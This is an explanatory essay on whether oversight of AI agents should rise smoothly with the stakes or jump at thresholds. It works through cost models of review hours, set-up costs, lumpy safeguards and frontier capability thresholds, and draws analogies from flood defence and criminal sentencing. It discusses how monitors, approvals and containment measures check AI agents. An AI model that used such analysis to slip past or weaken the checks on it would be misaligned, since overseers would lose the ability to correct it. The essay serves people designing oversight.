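# Should oversight of AI rise smoothly with the stakes or jump at thresholds?

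## Stakes, oversight and the three kinds of schedule

Organisations that use artificial intelligence have to decide how closely to check it. Few people dispute that a system able to do more harm deserves more checking. The disagreement is over whether checking should increase gradually with the possible harm, or stay level until the system crosses a threshold and then jump. A separate dispute is whether rare disasters deserve more attention than their low probability would suggest.

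A company might run an AI agent, an AI model with tools that let it act as well as answer questions. The agent drafts emails to customers, issues refunds, changes production code (the software customers are using) and orders laboratory supplies. Only a few employees have time to check its work. They could read every draft email and leave its other work unchecked, or approve each chemical order and review refunds once a month.

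| Task | Ordinary failure | Rare, bad failure | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft emails | A wrong or clumsy sentence | Confidential data reaches a stranger | Yes before sending, no afterwards |
| Issue refunds | A customer gets money not owed | The same error across thousands of accounts | Mostly, at some cost |
| Change production code | A small bug | A long outage or a security hole | The code yes, the outage no |
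| Order laboratory supplies | Wrong item or quantity | A dangerous chemical in untrained hands | The order yes, an injury no |

Agents already do work of this sort. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk of nearly a million agent actions from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, deploying fixes to production web applications 3.6, and sending meeting reminders 1.7. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Some of the actions may have been simulations, so the scores are useful for little beyond comparing actions with each other.

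Checking everything an AI agent does is rarely practical. Monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI. An agent is also much less useful if it has to wait for permission at every step.

### What oversight consists of

Oversight of an AI system means that people or technical monitors check what it does or may do, and have the power to correct or stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the word more narrowly, for governance and for review after the fact. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use. The wider definition of oversight covers both, but the difference in timing is important.

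Before release, the company can test the agent, cap its spending and decide which systems it may access. Passi and Singh (2026) call the user's part in this "steering" in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. During operation, people or monitoring software can watch the agent, approve individual actions or interrupt it. Afterwards, someone can read the logs to work out what happened.

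Review afterwards suits mistakes that the company can reverse, such as most refunds, but does little for an email that has already gone out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, payments, changes to production databases and releases of live code as actions for which later review alone may not be enough, because the irreversible outcome may leave too much residual risk (the risk that remains after oversight and other safeguards). An approval prompt has the same weakness if it appears after the agent has taken an irreversible action. The person then has no control over the action and has only received a notification, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it.

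Oversight intensity is how much oversight a system or action gets, and it has four parts:

- the share of actions that someone or something checks;
- the depth of each check, from a glance to a full reconstruction;
- the independence of the checker, since a second copy of the same model is liable to miss what the first one missed;
- the power to stop or correct the agent.

Even the power to stop an AI agent comes in degrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a "containment ladder" from IBM that begins with slowing the agent's use of its tools, then moves to isolating sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. But Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

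Combining the four parts into one number would be convenient. Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage (the share of actions checked), detection (the share of errors that a check finds) and remediation (the share of those errors that someone then corrects). Suppose one employee glances at every refund and spots a fifth of the errors, while a colleague studies a random fifth of the refunds and spots every error among them. If both can correct every error they find, both score 0.2.

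Suppose the glance always misses one kind of error, such as refunds to closed accounts, and the agent makes this error ten times. The first employee finds none. The colleague has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one, and can then look for the others. The two regimes are equal only for someone who does not care about errors of that kind. The product also leaves out independence. Any single score for oversight intensity requires choosing weights, and the right weights depend on which failures one fears.

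Anthropic's figures on real users show the same difficulty. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions of experience the figure passes 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Whether they exercise more or less oversight overall depends on how much weight an approval gets relative to an interruption.

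### Stakes as a spread of possible harms

The stakes of an action are a probability distribution over the amounts of harm it could cause, rather than a single figure. This idea has a long history in engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *sᵢ* has a probability *pᵢ* and a measure of damage *xᵢ*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets (*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*).

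The most familiar summary of such a set is the expected loss, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

It is one risk measure among several, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes, and it throws away a lot. Let one refund in a hundred be wrong, at a cost of $50. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50, or 50 cents per refund. Let one laboratory order in a million lead to an accident that costs $500,000. The expected loss is again 50 cents per order, though the worst case is ten thousand times larger. (The figures are invented, and real harms from a chemical accident would not all come in dollars.)

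Over 10,000 refunds the company loses about $5,000, give or take $500, and can budget for that. Over 10,000 orders it has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $500,000.

The two tasks look different on a graph with the size of the loss on the horizontal axis and the probability of a loss at least that large on the vertical axis. The refund is a tall, narrow block, 1% high and $50 wide. The order is a block one millionth high and $500,000 wide. The area under such a curve equals the expected loss, so the two blocks have the same area despite their different shapes. Kaplan and Garrick therefore object to defining risk as probability "times" consequence. They prefer probability *and* consequence, and identify risk with the curve itself rather than its mean. In their fuller treatment, a single curve is not enough, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain.

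Measuring stakes by the worst case alone is no better, because it leaves out probability. *Recursive Governance* (2026) does this when it rates the impact of AI agents in finance from 1 to 10 by the maximum harm a wrong output could do. It also gives its top score to agents that can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so the score already depends partly on oversight. This is circular, since adding a human check could lower the score, and the lower score could then justify removing the check. The stakes used to set oversight therefore have to measure the harm an action could do without that oversight.

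### Three schedules and their graphs

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that financial transfers, deletions and external messages can have different oversight regimes, but that each must be explicitly mapped to one. An oversight schedule is a mapping of this kind that assigns an oversight intensity to each level of stakes. Its graph has some summary of the stakes on the horizontal axis and oversight intensity on the vertical.

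On a graph, a smooth schedule is an unbroken rising line, so a small change in stakes brings only a small change in oversight. Suppose the company uses the size of a refund as a proxy for its stakes. It checks a share of refunds equal to the amount divided by $500, and all refunds of $500 or more. It then checks 39.8% of $199 refunds and 40.2% of $201 refunds. Below $500 this is a linear schedule, the special case in which oversight is strictly proportional to stakes, and its graph is a straight line from the origin. Other smooth schedules may rise steeply at first and then level off, or rise slowly at first and then steepen.

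The graph of a stepwise schedule is a staircase. Oversight is constant within each tier and jumps at the threshold between tiers. If the threshold is $200, the company might check no $199 refunds but every $201 refund, and it would treat a $5,000 refund the same as a $201 one.

Most published schemes for agents raise oversight in steps. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, have a human monitor low-risk systems and step in when needed, take part in the decisions of medium- and high-risk systems, and hold final authority over the system in the most sensitive situations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sorts individual actions instead. Low-risk reading of data goes ahead with logging, medium-risk operations pass through checks on a server, and external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from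 the owner. Under that scheme, the company's agent could draft an email with little oversight, but a $20 refund, a change to live code and an order of solvent would all fall in the top tier.

A tail-weighted schedule gives tasks that risk a rare, very large harm more oversight than their expected loss alone would justify. The tail is the extreme end of the distribution of outcomes. The refund and the laboratory order both have an expected loss of 50 cents, but the order gets more checking. A graph of oversight against expected loss therefore needs two curves, with the higher one for tasks that have a dangerous tail.

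A change of axis brings the single line back. Replace the expected loss with a sum that counts large harms more than in proportion, for instance

W = p₁x₁ᵃ + p₂x₂ᵃ + … + pₙxₙᵃ, with *a* greater than 1.

Setting *a* to 1 gives the expected loss again. If *a* is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the refund scores about 3.5 and the order about 354, a hundred times as much. A tail-weighted schedule, like any other, can be a smooth line or a staircase when plotted against W.

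Tail weighting can therefore be combined with either a smooth or a stepwise schedule. It determines how to value the stakes, while the shape of the schedule determines how oversight responds to that value. Decision analysts make a similar distinction. In a Hoover Institution essay on quantitative risk analysis, Paté-Cornell (2025) explains that the attitude to risk belongs in the utility function, the part of the calculation that puts a value on each outcome. The company could sample laboratory orders at a rate that rises gradually with W, which is smooth and tail-weighted. It could require a chemist's signature on every hazardous order, however unlikely an accident, which is stepwise and tail-weighted. It could also use either shape with plain expected loss. Someone who argues for thresholds because catastrophes matter most still needs a separate reason why the response to catastrophic stakes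 should jump.

### Triggers, and three kinds of threshold

The stakes of an action can't be measured directly, so a threshold has to sit on something measurable, its trigger, which may not track the stakes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents that need human approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The amount is a fair guide to the harm of a single mistaken refund, but a poor one for laboratory supplies, since a cheap reagent can be far more dangerous than an expensive centrifuge. A smooth schedule has the same weakness if it ties oversight to price.

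For the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, the debate centers on three candidate thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) orders them by how easy they are to measure and how closely they reflect what matters.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations specified in the EU AI Act. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it relates to risk only indirectly, through the abilities that more training tends to produce. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination.

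A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Leading AI companies base their safety frameworks on these thresholds. Capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute, but it is still a proxy because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what means they have and how well society has prepared.

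A risk threshold is set directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to do a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best kind in principle but the least usable at present, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

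Other specialists partly share this view. Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The respondents widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, and that different thresholds should serve different purposes. They were unsure how many tiers there should be. The organisers did not directly ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they concede that their questions may have implied this.

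Compute and capability thresholds solve little of the problem for the company with the agent. All four of its tasks run on the same model, so the email draft and the chemical order fall on the same side of any threshold for training compute or capabilities. The company or a regulator can use such a threshold to identify a model that needs attention, but someone still has to estimate what each action could do to divide that attention among the tasks.

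## The case for oversight that rises smoothly

Once the company has estimated how much harm each task could do, it has to decide how many hours people should spend overseeing it. The argument for increasing oversight smoothly with the stakes has three premises. The first is that stakes vary by degree. A $201 refund can do slightly more harm than a $199 one, and harm doesn't begin at any particular amount. The second is that oversight can be added in small amounts, since a reviewer can always read ten more lines of code or open one more order. The third is that each additional unit of oversight prevents less harm than the one before, because a competent reviewer finds the obvious problems first.

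If all three hold, the company should keep adding oversight to a task until the next unit would cost more than the harm it prevents. A task with slightly higher stakes reaches that point slightly later, so it gets slightly more oversight, with no jumps.

### The cheapest amount of review

Let V be the expected loss from a task with no oversight, in dollars. A reviewer who costs c dollars an hour spends x hours on it, and each hour removes the same fraction of whatever expected loss is left. The effectiveness per hour, k, sets the size of that fraction. After x hours the remaining expected loss is V·exp(−kx), where exp(−kx) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −kx. The company wants the smallest total of remaining loss and reviewer's bill:

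T(x) = V·exp(−kx) + cx

More review is worth buying as long as it cuts the loss faster than it adds to the bill. The loss falls at a rate of kV·exp(−kx) per hour and the bill rises at a rate of c, so the total is smallest where the two rates are equal. Solving kV·exp(−kx) = c for x gives

x = ln(kV/c)/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds only when kV exceeds c. Otherwise even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, and the best x is zero.

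If k = 0.5 and a reviewer costs c = $100 an hour (both invented values), each hour of review removes about 39% of the remaining expected loss. On a task with an expected loss of $1,000, the first hour saves $393, the second $239, the third $145 and the fourth $88, which is less than the reviewer costs. The optimal review time is about 3.2 hours.

| Expected loss without oversight | Best review time | Cost of that review | Expected loss left | Review time under strict proportion |
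|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 hours | $0 | $100 | 0.3 hours |
| $1,000 | 3.2 hours | $322 | $200 | 3.2 hours |
| $10,000 | 7.8 hours | $782 | $200 | 32 hours |
| $100,000 | 12.4 hours | $1,243 | $200 | 322 hours |

The best smooth schedule here is logarithmic, so every tenfold rise in stakes adds the same 4.6 hours of review. A schedule strictly proportional to the stakes that matches the optimum at $1,000 would assign about 320 hours to the $100,000 task. About 310 of those hours, costing about $31,000, would remove only the final $200 of expected loss. If the proportional schedule matched the optimum at $100,000 instead, the $10,000 task would get only an hour and a quarter of review, leaving about $5,400 of its expected loss in place.

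Under the cheapest schedule, every task that gets any review ends up with the same expected loss, $200, which is c divided by k, and the amount of review differs from task to task. Review starts at V = $200, but a task just above that point gets only a few minutes.

Spending 320 hours would be right if the $100,000 were the sum of a hundred separate tasks with an expected loss of $1,000 each, because each task would deserve 3.2 hours. Strict proportion suits stakes that grow because there is more of the same work, but it wastes time when a single task becomes more consequential.

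Dutch mathematicians reached a formula of this shape after the flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) calculated how far to raise the dikes. The probability that the sea would rise above a dike fell exponentially with the dike's height, while the cost of raising it grew roughly linearly. The best height, which corresponds to review hours here, rises with the logarithm of the value of what lies behind the dike.

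TU Delft's *Optimization Example* calculates an optimal dike height of 5.83 metres for South Holland, with a flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year. On the same figures, doubling the value at risk raises the optimal height by only 23 centimetres. Politicians later settled on a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, about twelve times higher, which in the model lowers the dike by only about 83 centimetres.

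Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it keeps the flood probability after each round of building fixed while the economy behind the dikes grows. This objection is about timing, and it also applies to AI agents. If a company sets review hours for an agent with a hundred customers, it has to revise them when the agent has a million.

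### When returns diminish differently

The logarithm comes from the assumption that each hour removes a constant fraction of the remaining loss. That assumption is reasonable for some faults. Suppose a fault shows up in a tenth of an agent's actions, and a reviewer reads a random sample of those actions. Each action read multiplies the chance of missing the fault by 0.9, so reading 22 actions reduces it to about 10%, and reading another 22 reduces it to about 1%.

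Returns may also diminish more slowly. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains Gordon and Loeb's model of how much a firm should spend on protecting a database. Its worked example divides the chance of a breach by a power of (1 + z), where z is the spending in millions of dollars. If the simplest version of this applies to review, x hours cut the expected loss from V to V/(1 + x). The best x is then √(V/c) − 1, and the four tasks in the table get 0, 2.2, 9 and 30.6 hours. These hours rise much faster with the stakes than under the logarithm, but still far more slowly than in proportion to them. The more slowly returns diminish, the closer the best schedule comes to a straight line, but it is nearly straight only when a reviewer's first hours achieve very little.

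For two broad classes of such curves, Gordon and Loeb showed that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on protection. The same ceiling holds in the review model, where spending reaches 37% of the expected loss when that loss is about $544 and falls to just over 1% when it is $100,000. Later researchers found curves that break the 37% rule, so the company should not assume it always holds.

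The best amount of oversight depends on how effective it is as well as on the stakes. In the same worked example, a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while one with an 80% chance gets less, because the example assumes that spending reduces risk faster on the more vulnerable database. Likewise, if an hour of review on a $10,000 task removes only 1% of the remaining loss, the formula recommends no review, which may be a good reason not to give the agent the task. A smooth schedule based on V alone assumes that every task is equally easy to check, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* concedes that there is no sure way to find out how productive the next dollar will be.

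A reviewer may also be unable to see some errors, however long the review takes. If such errors account for 5% of the expected loss on the $100,000 task, the best review time barely changes, from 12.4 hours to 12.3, but the remaining loss rises from $200 to $5,200. The original calculation for the Dutch dikes had a similar gap. It covered only water coming over the top, but dikes also fail when the ground or the dike itself gives way. According to TU Delft, river dikes built for water levels expected once in 1,250 years often turned out to have around a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. Making a dike higher does little to prevent such failures, and more hours of the same review do little to catch errors the reviewer cannot see, though a different kind of checker might catch them.

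The third premise can also fail outright. If a reviewer has to spend two hours learning how the code works before finding anything, the best amount of review can jump from zero to several hours as the stakes rise. Fixed costs of any kind can have this effect. Errors may also be unrelated, so that catching one doesn't help with the next. Every check of a $200 refund then saves the same amount on average, and the company should check all refunds above a break-even size and none below it. This second case is less likely with an AI agent than with a group of human clerks, because one model handles every refund and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

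### The damage from a misplaced line

A separate argument for smooth schedules comes from law. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), the law professor Adam Kolber compares a smooth rule to a dimmer switch, which brightens a room gradually, and a "bumpy" rule to an ordinary light switch. Under a bumpy rule in Arkansas, someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten years on top of the regular sentence. The extra penalty is the same at 100 feet as at 900, but at 1,001 feet there is none.

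Kolber accepts that the law has to draw lines, but he objects to the size of the jump. A flat $100 fine for speeding and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit both start at the same speed. If the limit is one mile per hour too low, the flat fine wrongly costs some drivers $100, while the graduated fine costs them $10.

Errors in drawing a line do more harm when prison terms depend on it. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) uses as its main example a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian. Whether this is manslaughter or murder depends on the degree of recklessness, and jurors have to draw the line without knowing the sentence for either crime. Suppose manslaughter carries up to ten years and murder eleven years to life. If the jury wrongly chooses murder in a borderline case, a judge with enough discretion can impose eleven years, only one more than the maximum for manslaughter.

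A high minimum sentence removes that cushion. In *Smith v. United States*, a man had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and the question was whether this counted as "using" a firearm in a drug crime. Lower courts had disagreed about such trades, but the Supreme Court ruled that they counted, which meant a minimum sentence of thirty years.

The same argument applies to the company's refunds. Suppose it checks every refund above $200 when the right threshold is $250. It then checks every refund between those amounts when it should check none of them. Under the smooth schedule, which checks a share of refunds equal to the amount divided by $500, a $50 error changes that share by ten percentage points for almost every refund below $500. The smooth schedule therefore produces small errors across many refunds, while the threshold produces large errors on a few. Spreading the error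 does less harm when the harm grows faster than the error, as it does near the optimum in the review model.

Kolber also assumes that the ideal punishment is smooth, because both desert and deterrence seem to call for sentences that rise gradually. For oversight, the equivalent assumption has to come from the cost model, which can support it only where returns diminish.

The recent online essay *brackets are a bad way to regulate* goes further than Kolber and rejects tiers for anything that varies by degree. Its main example is the US federal minimum sentence for trafficking cocaine, which is five years from 500 grams and ten years from 5 kilograms. A trafficker with 500 grams can add almost 4.5 kilograms without raising the minimum. The essay also cites eighteenth-century England, where stealing goods worth 12 pence was a capital crime. A thief who already faced hanging had little to lose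 by killing a witness, and juries sometimes lied about the value of the goods to keep it below 12 pence.

The proposed replacement is the formula 0.80 × (grams − 500)^0.30 years. The author intends it to give five years at 500 grams and ten at 5 kilograms. It does give ten at 5 kilograms, but it gives zero at 500 grams and doesn't reach five years until about 950 grams. The author points out that anyone can verify a published formula, and checking this one reveals the error. The same mistake would have been hard to miss in a table of brackets.

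One reader of the essay objected that the weight of drugs people hold can indicate a difference in kind, whether they plan to use the drugs or sell them. The reply was that this justifies one jump, at the weight that separates users from dealers, but not a second at 5 kilograms. That seems right, and it applies to AI agents too. Reading a database and deleting it are different in kind, so a jump in oversight between the two is easy to defend. Adding five more tiers for deletion would require a separate reason for each.

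### Can anyone run a curve?

Oversight that jumps at thresholds requires the company to know only which side of a threshold a task falls on, while oversight that rises smoothly requires it to know exactly how high the task's stakes are. Kolber concedes that the first is generally easier to determine. Katz and Sandroni argue in a 2021 journal issue on legal discontinuity that some cases may not fit on a single scale.

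A logarithmic schedule can work with rough estimates. If the company's estimate of V is wrong by a factor of two, the recommended review time changes by 1.4 hours. Van Dantzig had the same difficulty with his "doubtful constants", which included the rate at which the land was sinking and the value of everything behind the dikes. Setting every constant to its most pessimistic reasonable value gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, while more plausible combinations gave about 6 metres. Uncertainty about nearly every input therefore changed the answer by around 12%. A schedule that follows a square root or a straight line would be more sensitive to such errors. A stepwise schedule also needs good estimates, at least for tasks near a threshold, where a small error changes the tier.

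Smooth rules may also give people less to dispute. In US accident law, many states once denied all compensation to injured people who were even slightly at fault. Most have switched to comparative negligence, which reduces compensation in proportion to the injured person's share of the blame. *Appellate Caseload and the Switch to Comparative Negligence* reports that states switched sooner if their appeal courts' caseloads were growing faster, and that some judges expected the change to reduce appeals. This leaves open whether appeals fell. The gains from smoothing can also be modest. The editors' *Introduction* to the issue on legal discontinuity describes Mark Spottswood's simulation of civil lawsuits under three burdens of proof. A rule that scaled damages linearly with the jury's confidence encouraged settlements only slightly better than the existing all-or-nothing rule, and a rule halfway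 between the two did about as well as the existing one.

Even with perfect measurement of the stakes, the response may rise in jumps. Kolber admits that the step from no nights in prison to one is far larger than the step from 999 to 1,000. Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts smoothness as the ideal but doubts that courts can achieve it while prison exists. Since 1989, Rhode Island has let eligible people serve two days of monitored home confinement in place of each day in prison, and every one of them has chosen home confinement. They evidently do not regard the two as equal, so a conversion rate that looks smooth can still leave a jump between the two punishments.

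An action either waits for a person's approval or goes ahead, but the share of actions that wait can rise smoothly with the stakes. The company can send a random 5% of its solvent orders to a chemist, then 6%, then 10%. A commenter on the brackets essay suggested a similar lottery for jail, and another reader replied that people dislike arbitrary punishment. That objection has little force here because a random check punishes nobody. However, the chemist will never see most of the orders, which is tolerable for errors that repeat but much less so for a single order that could injure someone.

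Equal treatment is a more serious worry. Fixed minimums and maximums limit what a judge can do, and Kolber allows that this may reduce racial and other biases. But the bias comes from discretion, and a smooth rule need not leave any discretion. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit gives a police officer no more freedom than a flat $100. Thresholds don't guarantee equal treatment either, since they treat near-identical refunds differently if they fall on opposite sides of a line. The worry is stronger where someone has to judge the stakes. A manager who can score a project anywhere from 0 to 100 can favour it by lowering its score a few points, which may gain less than moving it from "high" to "low" but is harder to spot.

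People who apply a rule on the spot also need one they can remember. Kolber gives the example of US police officers, who can make some arrests without a warrant if the crime is a felony. The felony line is a poor guide to how serious a crime is, but he can't think of a better one that officers could use. A program that routes an agent's actions to reviewers doesn't need a memorable rule, because it can look up a different sampling rate for every refund. Online calculators already do something similar with child-support formulas, which 41 US states have, according to the brackets essay.

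An outside auditor's job is harder but still possible. Suppose the curve requires the company to review 40% of refunds of about $200, and the auditor pulls 1,000 of them from the records. About 400 should show signs of review, give or take 15 or so. If only 340 do, the company has almost certainly reviewed fewer than required. A single unreviewed refund no longer proves a breach, as it would under a staircase that required review of every refund above $200. Compliance with a sampling rate is therefore easy to test for work that an agent does thousands of times, but nearly impossible to test for a decision that comes up once a year, such as whether to release a new model.

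Insurance can produce a smooth schedule without anyone prescribing it. Van Dantzig treated the flood calculation as an insurance problem, in which a fund earns enough interest to cover the expected losses of every future year. Suppose an insurer charges the company a premium equal to the expected loss that remains after x hours of review, V·exp(−kx). The company's total bill is the premium plus the reviewer's fee, which equals T(x) in the review model, so the company saves money by choosing the best x. The premium is proportional to the remaining risk, while the hours of review it encourages still grow with the logarithm of V.

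This works only if the insurer can see how much review takes place, can estimate the losses, and covers harm to other people as well as to the company. An extended version of the Gordon–Loeb model includes those outside losses along with the firm's own in calculating the best level of protection for society. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm from the $10,000 task, it will buy 3.2 hours of review instead of 7.8, leaving an expected loss of $2,000 instead of $200. Other people will bear $1,800 of that loss, and the premium will include their share only if the law makes the company liable for it.

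## The case for thresholds

The argument for a smooth schedule works only if stakes vary by degree, oversight can be added in small amounts, and the returns on oversight diminish from the first hour. Four of the five main arguments for thresholds depend on one of these premises being false. The fifth is that, even if all three are true, people can enforce and defend a threshold more easily than a smooth schedule.

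### Paying before the first hour

Reviewing an agent's work often costs something before anyone has checked a single action. The reviewer needs access to the records, a safe copy of the system to test on, and time to learn how the code works. Call this set-up cost F, and let V again be the expected loss without oversight, k the reviewer's effectiveness and c the hourly fee. The cost of no review is still V, but for any review time x above zero the total becomes

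T(x) = V·exp(−kx) + cx + F

The set-up cost has no effect on how long a review should last, because the company pays the same F for one hour as for ten. The best time is still ln(kV/c)/k, and it still leaves an expected loss of c/k. But the set-up cost does affect whether to begin. Review is worthwhile only if

V > F + (c/k)·ln(kV/c) + c/k

where the right-hand side adds up the set-up cost, the reviewer's fee and the loss that remains.

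With k = 0.5, c = $100 and a set-up cost of $1,000, the two sides are equal when V is about $1,618. A company that skips the review loses $1,618 on average. One that pays for it spends $1,000 on set-up and $418 on the reviewer, and still loses $200 on average, for the same total. The best amount of review therefore jumps from zero to about 4.2 hours as V passes $1,618. Without the set-up cost, review starts at a few minutes once V passes $200.

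Oddly, tasks just under the threshold end up more dangerous than tasks far above it. A $1,600 task keeps its whole expected loss, while a $100,000 task keeps only $200.

Misplacing this threshold costs little, even though a jump of four hours looks like the sort of line Kolber warns about. If the company sets it at $1,700 by mistake, a $1,699 task gets no review when it should get 4.3 hours. The mistake costs about $71, because the review would have cost nearly as much as it saved. A misplaced threshold can change review time by hours and still lose little money, provided that it is close to the break-even point.

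The argument justifies only one jump, though, at the point where review begins. A second jump would require a second set-up cost. Above the threshold, review hours follow the same logarithmic curve as before, and a $10,000 task still gets 7.8 hours.

Tasks can also share a set-up cost. *Slices and Lumps* (Fennell 2019), a book about things that come in indivisible units, points out that being unable to make half a widget hardly matters to a factory that makes hundreds a day. If a hundred similar tasks share the $1,000, each task's share is $10, and review starts at about $270 with a jump to 36 minutes. This hundredfold cut in the set-up cost makes the jump only seven times smaller.

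### Safeguards that come whole

A bridge with one section missing is worthless. Economists call such goods lumpy. Fennell observes that lumpiness can reverse the law of diminishing returns, since the early units bring no return until the last one is in place.

Some safeguards do little until they are complete. A secure facility for storing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model) gives little protection if thieves can walk in through an unfinished wing. An independent audit needs both an outside auditor and access to the records, and it may find nothing if either is missing.

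The cost model gives the stakes at which a safeguard of this kind is worth buying. Suppose again that the company's own reviewer can't see the errors behind 5% of the expected loss. An outside audit costs $20,000 and would prevent half of the losses from those errors, or 2.5% of V. (These figures are invented too.) The audit pays for itself once V passes $800,000. The company should commission the full audit above that level and none of it below, so the jump is in the kind of oversight rather than the number of hours.

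But things that seem indivisible are often just expensive to divide. Fennell describes how the cruise line Silversea cut a 642-foot ship in half to insert a 49-foot section, which took roughly 450,000 worker-hours and added about 12% to passenger capacity. New technology has made other things much easier to divide, and people now rent cars and homes in smaller portions than anyone used to sell. Likewise, an auditor can examine one component of an agent, and a company with fifty agents can pick five at random for a full audit.

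A lottery doesn't work for the secured facility. The theft of model weights can't be undone, so locks that work nine nights out of ten are close to useless against a patient thief. A lottery also doesn't help a company that makes one big decision a year. Fennell quotes an economist's remark that one more car means little to a car manufacturer and a great deal to a household. Similarly, a company with thousands of routine agents can average out indivisible safeguards across them, but a company about to release its only frontier model has no other cases to average over.

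### When the danger itself jumps

So far the stakes have risen gradually while the response has jumped, but the stakes may jump too. Some harms require every one of several steps to succeed, so a model that can help with most of the steps may add little danger until it can help with the rest.

Suppose a criminal needs to complete five steps and has a 10% chance of managing each one unaided, but is certain to complete any step a model helps with. Without help, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Help with one step raises it to 1 in 10,000, help with four raises it to 1 in 10, and help with all five makes success certain. Help with the last step therefore adds 10,000 times as much probability as help with the first.

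The same numbers can support a smooth rise in oversight, even though they seem to make a strong case for a threshold at the last missing ability. Each ability, including the last, multiplies the danger by ten, so under the logarithmic schedule each one adds the same 4.6 hours of review once the stakes justify any review at all. A real jump needs one step that is far harder than the others. If only one attempt in a million would get past that step unaided, a model that removes the obstacle multiplies the stakes by a million and adds nearly 28 hours at once.

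Abilities may also arrive gradually. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of the five steps, it completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 70% per step the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The increase is steep but continuous. Would-be criminals also differ in which steps they can already manage, so an ability that lets one person complete the chain isn't enough for another. Across a large population, the number of people who can complete it therefore rises smoothly.

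The company may not know where the jump in harm is. Suppose a model will cause $10 million of harm once its score on a capability test passes some threshold between 50 and 60 points, with every position in that range equally likely. The *expected* loss then rises steadily, by $1 million per point. Yet the cheapest review time, with k and c as before, goes from zero at 50 points to 17 hours at 51, and only to about 21.6 hours at 60. Not knowing where the danger begins therefore does little to remove the jump in oversight, but moves it to the lower end of the uncertain range.

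A smooth schedule would handle all of this correctly if anyone could measure the stakes directly, because oversight would jump when the stakes did. The chain argument is about what should trigger more oversight. A company that can measure only capability may need to increase oversight sharply after a small rise in the test score, even if it believes that oversight should be a smooth function of the harm.

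### Lines drawn in advance

Even where danger, review and returns all change gradually, somebody has to apply the schedule, often under pressure to be lenient. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) sets out the economics of deciding in advance. A law is a rule to the extent that lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard to the extent that a court settles it afterwards. For example, a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would prohibit releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a judge to decide which substances are hazardous.

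Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to study what is being regulated first. They take less work to apply, and people follow them more closely because it is easier to find out what they require. A rule is written once but saves work each time it is applied, so rules suit conduct that is frequent. Kaplow's example is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, where thousands of small businesses would otherwise each have to investigate the same chemicals. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, a rule may never save enough work to justify writing it.

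By this test, the company should have a fixed rule for refunds and use judgement for requests nobody has seen before. The test gives less support to fixed lines for releasing frontier models, since releases are rare and each model differs from the last, so the case for a line there has to rest on commitment.

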